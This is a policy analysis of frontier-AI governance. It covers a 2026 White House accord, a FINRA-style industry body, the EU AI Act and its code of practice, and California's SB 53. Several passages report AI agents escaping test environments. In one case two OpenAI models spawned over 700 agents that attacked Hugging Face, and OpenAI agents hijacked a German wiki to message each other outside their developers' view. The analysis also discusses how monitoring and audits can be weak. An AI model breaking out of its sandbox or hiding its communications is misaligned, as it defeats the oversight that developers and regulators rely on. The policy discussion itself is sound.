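On 29 September 2026, Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, did not sign it.

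The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in relation to cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
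2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The words about hacking were topical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their test environments.

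The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They acknowledged that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and committed to the four layers whether or not that happens. The acknowledgment is useful because these companies might otherwise oppose such a law, but it doesn't oblige them to support any particular bill. On the day he signed, Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion.

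The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it has no penalties, no certification scheme and no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord does not name the auditors or explain what would make them qualified and independent. It also does not require a company to publish an audit, so the public may have to take the company's word that it passed. The board committee has to see that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require the company to delay a release until it does.

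The standard for the audits is also weak. An auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer sets its monitoring software to raise an alarm only when a model has tried to break into ten outside systems, software that raises no alarm for the first nine is operating as intended. A good auditor would object to the setting, but nothing in the accord gives that objection any weight. In this respect the accord resembles a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

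Companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, as WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes. The accord adds to the 2023 White House commitments, which included outside testing, but mostly of models. Under the accord, an auditor would examine the company's controls and report to directors who do not run the business day to day. When the product team wants to launch and the safety team has found a problem, it helps to have someone above both teams who must read the auditor's report.

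### The first deadlines

Trump also promised a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and an official to oversee the accord. By December the administration had an AI task force, whose members met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
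| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had none. On 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that refuses to answer will look bad. The last milestone is less firm than the others, because a company whose committee first meets in March can say it aimed for January.

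The order of the steps is a little awkward. Companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will audit against. The board committee's first review is due on the same day as the standards. By then the committee can check whether the company has hired a team and written its rules, but it can hardly tell whether the rules work. The White House also did not explain whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a different one for each. Six different minimums would be as hard to compare as the companies' safety frameworks.

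### Who has the expertise

The best argument for letting the industry run its own standards body is that AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations paper on an American AI regulator describes this talent as scarcer than anything else the body would need. The government has had trouble keeping even a few senior people. Chris Fall resigned as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Excluding candidates for that kind of reason rules out a large share of the people who could do the job well. An industry-funded body could pay competitive salaries and would be less exposed to this kind of politics.

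Speed is a less certain advantage. Quarterly tests would be far quicker than the three years that an ISO standard can take, but a body that followed FINRA's design exactly would need the SEC's approval for each new rule, usually after a public comment period. Hassabis's schedule would work only if the tests did not count as rules. For example, the SEC could approve a rule that developers must pass the body's current tests, and let the body decide what those tests contain. This would avoid the delay, but the SEC would be approving the rule without knowing how strict it would be.

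The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the accord's flexibility. Companies can choose auditors without the government having to license them, and can change their controls as models change. Cato also expects some enforcement, because a company that breaks a public promise might face action by the Federal Trade Commission. But it worries that the accord says little about what the government owes companies in return. No text specifies who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. The government could still use export controls, as it did against Anthropic before the accord, on a company that had kept all its promises. If so, companies have accepted duties without getting the predictability that made them want a regulator.

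That is a good argument for writing down the government's powers but a weaker one for keeping the system voluntary, because a statute could limit the government far more firmly than voluntary promises can. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, drew the opposite conclusion from the accord's vagueness. He told reporters that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

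### Who pays for the rules

FINRA has thousands of members, so losing any one of them would hardly affect it. A frontier AI body might have six. If they shared the costs equally, each would provide about 17% of the budget, and while membership was voluntary, any of them could leave after a harsh review and stop paying. Even with compulsory fees, the body would find it hard to use its strongest penalty, expulsion, and its members would know that. FINRA can expel four firms in a year without most investors noticing, but expelling Google would affect hundreds of millions of users.

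Smaller penalties might not be enough either. In the earlier example of the ten developers, a company gains $50 million by skipping a month of safety testing, so it would still come out ahead after a fine as large as Robinhood's $26 million. An AI body would need fines that grow with a company's revenue, or the power to delay a release, since a delay costs a developer more when the launch is bigger.

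The Council on Foreign Relations piece compares industry funding with that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It notes that FINRA's public majority is meant to prevent this conflict of interest, but that public members can acquire new ties and interests and gradually stop putting the public first. About three months after the piece was written, FINRA asked to drop the public majority.

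They propose separating three jobs, in both organisation and funding. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and would take no money from AI companies. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through the benchmark developer MLCommons. Evaluation would be a third, separate job. This division is sensible because a small change in wording saves a developer the most money when it is made to a definition. Writing definitions is also much cheaper than running large tests, so neutral funding should be easier to find. However, a group that relies on Congress for that funding may have its budget cut if it antagonises a large company with effective lobbyists.

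Even a financially independent body could see only what developers chose to show it, because outsiders can currently test a model only when its developer agrees, under a confidentiality contract and one release at a time. The paper also raises a problem that FINRA never had. If a test shows that a model can break widely used encryption, the result is a national security secret, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. If intelligence agencies took control of its findings, the body might be safer but could publish very little. Allied governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are also unlikely to accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards.

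### Whether newcomers would lose out

A rule that costs every company the same amount hurts small ones most. Burton (2017), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, blamed FINRA's rules for part of the decline in small brokerages. He thought this also harmed new businesses, because they often raise money through small brokers. Mergers and cheap online trading must have contributed to the decline too, so it is hard to tell how much FINRA's rules mattered. Some in Congress want to abolish the arrangement, and a bill described in The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* would move FINRA's powers to the SEC, though some doubt that the SEC has enough staff to use them.

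Burton complains that FINRA is a burden and Bennett that it is too soft, and both may be right. A small broker has to pay for compliance staff it can barely afford, while a large one treats the occasional fine as a business expense. An industry-run AI body could easily have the same uneven effect on small and large AI companies.

Hassabis tries to avoid it by exempting everyone below the frontier and giving open-source developers a voice on the board. This should work for a start-up with a modest model. It helps less once the start-up can compete with Google, because the start-up then crosses the threshold and has to satisfy a body that Google helps pay for. The threshold would also move, and leading companies that wanted to slow a rival could argue for lowering it slightly and have a respectable safety reason.

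Cato similarly notes that smaller companies had no part in writing the accord, whose rules may one day apply to them. It adds that a new frontier developer that never signed the accord can ignore it, at least until courts start to treat the four layers as normal industry practice. Newcomers could therefore escape the accord too easily in 2027 and have too little influence over it if it later becomes law.

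A presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. The government did not publish the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI developers were unhappy about this. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) objects in particular to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

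Some secrecy is reasonable, since published test questions would soon be useless. But a company can know which dangers the government tests for, how long the review takes and what happens if it fails, without seeing the questions. A start-up that has to guess these things will find it much harder to plan a release than a company whose chief executive has personal access to the president.

Incumbents' self-interest doesn't fully explain the idea. Meta, one of the largest incumbents, opposed it, while Cato and the coalition, which have little else in common, both want clearer rules. Most of the entrenchment risk comes from features that legislators could change. They could make fees rise with revenue, reserve board seats for smaller developers, and require the supervising agency to approve any change to the threshold after hearing from the companies the change would newly cover. The conflict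 of interest is harder to remove, because developers will have a large influence on the rules as long as they supply most of the money and experts, however board seats are allocated.

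## How European law gives weight to codes and standards

The six companies that signed the White House accord can largely decide for themselves what its promises mean, because no law enforces them. The European Union starts with a binding legal duty and uses standards and codes to fill in the details. Following these documents is voluntary, but it is usually the easiest way for companies to show that they have met the duty.

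### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

The EU has regulated toys, machinery and many other products this way since the 1980s. For high-risk AI systems, the method has five steps:

1. The AI Act sets a broad duty. For example, providers of high-risk systems must have a quality management system.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that supplies the detail.
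3. Their committee writes the standard and the two bodies adopt it, which took 38 months for EN 18286, the one on quality management.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a review of substance. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
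5. Whoever follows the standard now benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities take the company to meet the legal duties that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that its system is accurate and secure.

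Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. The first follows EN 18286 and can answer an inspector by going through the standard clause by clause. An inspector who still thinks its quality management is inadequate has to explain why. The second has designed its own quality system, which may well be better than the standard, but it has to persuade the inspector of that from scratch, without being sure beforehand what evidence will be enough.

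The standard is therefore voluntary in law but hard to avoid in practice. Auditors will know it, and a customer can demand it in one line of a contract. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they apply harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must bring in an outside assessor. Small companies have the most reason to follow the standard, since few can afford to build and defend an alternative.

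If suitable standards don't arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself under Article 41, and following them creates the same presumption of conformity. In principle, this stops anyone from blocking the rules by stalling a standards committee, but the EU responded to the late AI standards mainly by postponing the rules.

### The duties for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to nearly all providers of these models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

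Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. These duties are binding but hardly more specific than the promises of 2023, so a developer and a regulator could argue for years about what counts as adequate.

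Article 40 also provides for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covered only high-risk systems. Until a standard exists, providers may use a code of practice to show that they comply. Under Article 56, the code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules, which gave developers a reason to help write one. The code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was adequate.

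A company can now show compliance in different ways, with different legal effects:

| Route | Who writes it | Effect for a company that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity |
| Common specification | The Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, for general-purpose models | Accepted way to show compliance, without a presumption |
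| The company's own method | The company | The company must show that the method is adequate |

Under the code's stated objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find a company in breach of the law even if it had followed every measure in the code, though the Commission would have some difficulty explaining why it had judged the code adequate. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU.

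### What the safety and security chapter requires

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, according to Outlook Business (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Nine of the experts led the work on that chapter, with the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake as chairs. Marta Ziosi, one of the vice-chairs, also co-wrote the interview study of standards bodies.

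*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A developer first writes a safety framework and, within five business days of approving it, gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. At least once a year after releasing a model, the developer must check whether the framework is still good enough and record any departures from it.

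For each model, the developer must examine at least four risks: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer defines measurable levels of risk, called tiers, and justifies which tiers it considers acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If the model's risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again. If the model is already on sale, the developer may have to restrict or recall it.

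The code makes outside testing the default. It also specifies how long independent evaluators should get and what they can publish, which the Paris Call's clause on them left open. Testers should have enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. After release, the developer must give outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

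A developer can skip outside testing before release only if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for testers and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is a sufficient search. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could advertise on unattractive terms, but it would have to explain the failed search to the AI Office and treat the missing tests as added uncertainty about the risk.

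Developers must protect models against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop similar attackers. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

The developer must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the day it goes on the market. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than the average score. With the AI Office's consent, a developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its safety report 16 business days later. If that release had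 counted as placing the model on the market, Google would have missed even the extended deadline.

The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident depend on the harm, and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen model weights | 5 days |
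| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### How the code builds on the Seoul promises

Companies could build on the promises they had made at Seoul to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. METR compared the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 with the code's measures. They match fairly closely on risks that companies already worried about, such as biological weapons and hacking, but poorly on manipulation, which only Google DeepMind and Nvidia listed among the risks they covered. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, so each has to assess manipulation for every model with systemic risk. They may do so in documents that the public hasn't seen.

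A developer can make a model look safe by testing it without the tools or extra training that a determined attacker would use. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks addressed this problem, while those of Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI did not. The code requires testers to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could. This is a much better test than asking the model for dangerous instructions and recording its refusal.

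The Seoul signatories promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risk below their threshold. The code has a similar rule and still lets developers choose the threshold, but they have to justify their choice to a regulator that can ask for more evidence. The rule has no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Anthropic's own policy now has such an exception, but as a signatory of the code the company is still committed to proceeding only if it finds the risks acceptable.

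Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "as appropriate" throughout the companies' frameworks. The code also uses "appropriate" often, but defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, using methods at least as good as accepted best practice. The AI Office can therefore dispute a company's choice on the evidence, which would be harder with a framework that leaves the word undefined.

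The public, however, may see less than the Seoul promise suggested. The code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and it lets them remove sensitive commercial information. Mistral, for example, signed the code but still had no published framework in June 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has given one to the AI Office.

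### Who signed and what refusal changes

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as several smaller European firms. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

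Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. The code is indeed far more detailed than Articles 53 and 55. For instance, the Act requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't mention the background checks that the code lists for employees who could access unreleased model weights. But some document has to add this detail so that people can tell whether a company complies, and Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code.

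According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code, a company that doesn't follow the code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Meta could therefore still end up going through the code line by line. It may also receive more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what the company does.

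The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Commission promised to treat them as acting in good faith at the start if they could not implement everything at once, such as costly security measures.

A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but it still has the same legal duties and loses its easiest way of showing that it meets them. The code differs in this respect from the Seoul commitments, which a company can leave without owing anyone an explanation.

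### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year and had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation until then. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it.

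Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A developer with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, much more than the $50 million that a company gained by skipping safety tests in the earlier example of the ten developers. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can ask for its source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

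About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to the news agency Agence Europe. They have to oversee companies that can put far larger teams on a single model, so the Office will probably depend heavily on outside experts and on what those companies tell it.

On 29 August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. In one set, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. A company can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model.

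The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. By then, several developers had admitted that AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. In one case, two OpenAI models under test set up more than 700 agents that together attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

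The two companies answered, but on 6 November the AI Office sent them further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that these had not given the Commission an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

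The code's deadlines for reporting an incident begin only when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer with poor monitoring learns of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report, which is a serious weakness in any system of incident reports. The code does require developers to look for incidents, including in press reports and research papers, but the AI Office will find it difficult to show that a company should have noticed one sooner.

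Timing also matters for OpenAI's report on a disused German wiki that its agents had taken over to send each other messages. The incident dated from the spring, but a Commission spokesperson would not disclose when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of its model's role. Without knowing when OpenAI learned this and when it filed the report, outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

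A legal dispute could limit all of this. Article 2 of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escaped agents. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports. The Commission's view makes sense as a way to protect companies, since an agent's break-in harms them whether or not the model is on sale. But the wording of the exemption gives the developers a respectable case. The code covers models during development, but it cannot extend the Act, so the EU's courts may have to decide.

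Virkkunen called requests for information the first step and a formal investigation a possible later one, although Punto Informatico describes the Commission's action as an investigation. When she spoke in November, enforcement against frontier developers had not gone beyond these requests.

### The Digital Omnibus

General-purpose models and high-risk systems both lacked harmonised standards when their rules were due to apply. The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, for which it had the code that its experts wrote in less than a year. It changed the timetable for high-risk systems through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

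The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission proposed the package in November 2025 and that it came into force on 27 July 2026. The main high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later. The dates below are from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and, for general-purpose models, from Wilson Sonsini and Lawfare.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
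| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Waiting for the standards is fair to companies that would otherwise have had to guess what the Act required. But it also lets a slow committee delay a law that an elected parliament has passed. People who apply for a job through an AI system had no say in the committee's pace, and they will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

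### Whether private bodies should write the detail of law

The Omnibus strengthens a long-standing objection to the EU's method, which is that CEN and CENELEC are private associations, yet their standards largely determine what companies do to comply. This raises little concern when a standard covers the strength of a bolt. But a standard for AI may have to address how much worse a hiring system can perform for women than for men, and engineers have no special authority on that question. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the real rule-making under the Act would take place in standardisation.

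Defenders reply that public authorities keep control. The Commission sends officials to the committee's meetings, although they don't write the standards, and it can refuse to cite a text. It has used this influence, for instance by rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the quality management standard. It can also write common specifications to use in place of a harmonised standard. The EU's courts can interpret harmonised standards because they treat them as part of EU law.

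The reply works well against a standard that contradicts the Act, but less well where the Act leaves a choice open, because the Commission then has little to check the committee's choice against. Defenders also point out that companies remain free to meet the law in another way, but this mainly protects companies that find the standard too strict. A job applicant who finds it too lenient would have to persuade an authority or a court that following it was not enough.

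People also need to be able to read the rules. A parent checking whether a chemistry set is legal, for example, needs the same text as its manufacturer. The Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on access to harmonised standards arose because the Commission had refused to give two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety.

Standards bodies answer that they would lose income, and ISO may be less willing to let Europe adopt its standards if the EU gives the texts away. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) counted the ruling among several threats to the presumption of conformity for AI systems. The standards bodies' objections are a reason to fund standards publicly rather than to restrict access to the law, and the funding would be small beside the cost of complying. The code avoids the problem because the Commission publishes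 it free of charge. Zacherl, one of its vice-chairs, also put the whole text on an unofficial website with explanations (*Code of Practice*, 2025).

A freely available text can still be diluted while companies, governments and campaigners argue over it. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) told members of the European Parliament in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that the code was at the centre of heated discussions. The third draft, from March 2025, had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The drafters also decided against performance indicators, which would have measured each commitment's success, and told readers of the third draft (European Commission, 2025) not to expect any in the final version.

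The drop from 16 commitments to ten is weak evidence of dilution, because drafters can merge commitments without removing any duties. The missing indicators are a better reason for concern, because their absence leaves each developer to propose how much risk is acceptable and the AI Office to decide case by case whether to object. The final text does contain some firm numbers, including the deadlines for reporting incidents and the limit on delaying researchers' findings. The drafters could also reply that a fixed target for a dangerous ability would soon have been out of date.

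The code can still become stricter. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027, and it will then invite signatories to sign any new version. Companies can decline to sign a stricter version, but their refusal would matter less if the AI Office had by then shown that it demands equally good evidence from non-signatories such as Meta.

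## American laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, but leaves most of the content to them. Under the EU's code of practice, officials can object to the risks a developer proposes to accept, but California officials have no such power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

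A year before signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, an emergency shutdown mechanism and clearer liability for harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that settled for transparency instead of regulatory control.

### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

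The frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

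Besides complying with its framework and reviewing it every year, a large developer must:

- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
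- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

A company that trains such large models but has less revenue doesn't need a framework. It still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

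Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that two outside teams will attack a model's safeguards before every release. In 2025, a developer that used only one team would have faced some criticism. Since January 2026, the Attorney General has been able to sue it for breaking its framework. If the developer also wrote in its release report that it had followed the framework, that false statement could be a second violation. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or that two teams are better than one.

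Because the law binds developers to their own safety frameworks, California's legislators didn't have to pick the test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. They noted in the law's findings that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

### What the company still decides

The drawback is that a vaguely worded framework binds a developer to little. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices, and the law uses the same verb for outside assessments. A developer could therefore probably comply by explaining that it reads ISO standards but doesn't adopt them, or that it sees no need for outside assessors. The law also offers no presumption of conformity to companies that follow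 a standard.

A standard can still gain legal force if a developer chooses to include it in its framework. A company that writes RAND's SL3 security measures into its framework has to maintain them, because it must comply with the framework. But this gives companies a reason to avoid such specific commitments. It is much harder to show that a developer violated a statement that it "may consider" outside tests than a promise to run two. Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such vague wording in frameworks before the law took effect, and a cautious lawyer would now recommend more of it.

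A company can also replace a promise it no longer wants to keep. The law requires it to justify a material change, but nobody has to accept the justification, and the law doesn't define "material". The company also has 30 days to publish the changed framework, so it could drop its second outside test on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the new framework on 1 July. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law doesn't prohibit such a change.

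This flexibility has a reasonable defence. If developers could never loosen a framework, they would start with the weakest one possible and never add anything experimental. The duty to publish and explain changes also gives journalists and employees something specific to challenge. But it doesn't address the competitive pressure that makes companies weaken their promises.

The fines are too small to offset that pressure. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large. The EU's maximum is at least 3%. In the earlier example of the ten developers, a company that gained $50 million by skipping a month of testing would still be $49 million ahead after paying one maximum fine. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so fines for several breaches could add up, and the damage to a company's reputation from a public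 lawsuit by the state might hurt it more than the fine.

Only the Attorney General can seek these fines, so enforcement depends on the priorities and expertise of one office. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been hiring specialists for an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

### Models below the computing threshold

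On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. These figures raise doubts about which models SB 53 covers.

The law may still cover Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, even if it never releases that model. Kaplan also said only "most", so some released models may be above the threshold. Once a company with enough revenue has crossed it, the company must have a framework and comply with it, whatever the size of its other models. But most of the law's duties apply to "frontier models", and a smaller model isn't one, however capable it is.

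| Duty of a large frontier developer | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Its smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must cover the model | May leave them out |
| Report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Required | Not required |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Required | Encouraged |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Applies | Applies |

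A developer may choose to include smaller models in its framework, but it is unclear whether ignoring the framework for one of those models would break the law. A large developer can be fined for any failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which seems to include every promise in the document. However, the law defines both the framework and catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, so a developer could argue that its legal duty does not extend to smaller ones.

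Under the counting rule, a developer has to add the computing it uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. If it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Training a smaller model on a larger one's answers can pass on abilities with little computing, but the rule doesn't mention the computing that went into the larger model. Kaplan may also have counted differently from the statute.

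Signs of this problem appeared before Newsom signed the law. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, relayed a message from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ model. OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had used less computing than its predecessor for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers had found more efficient ways to use computing to improve performance.

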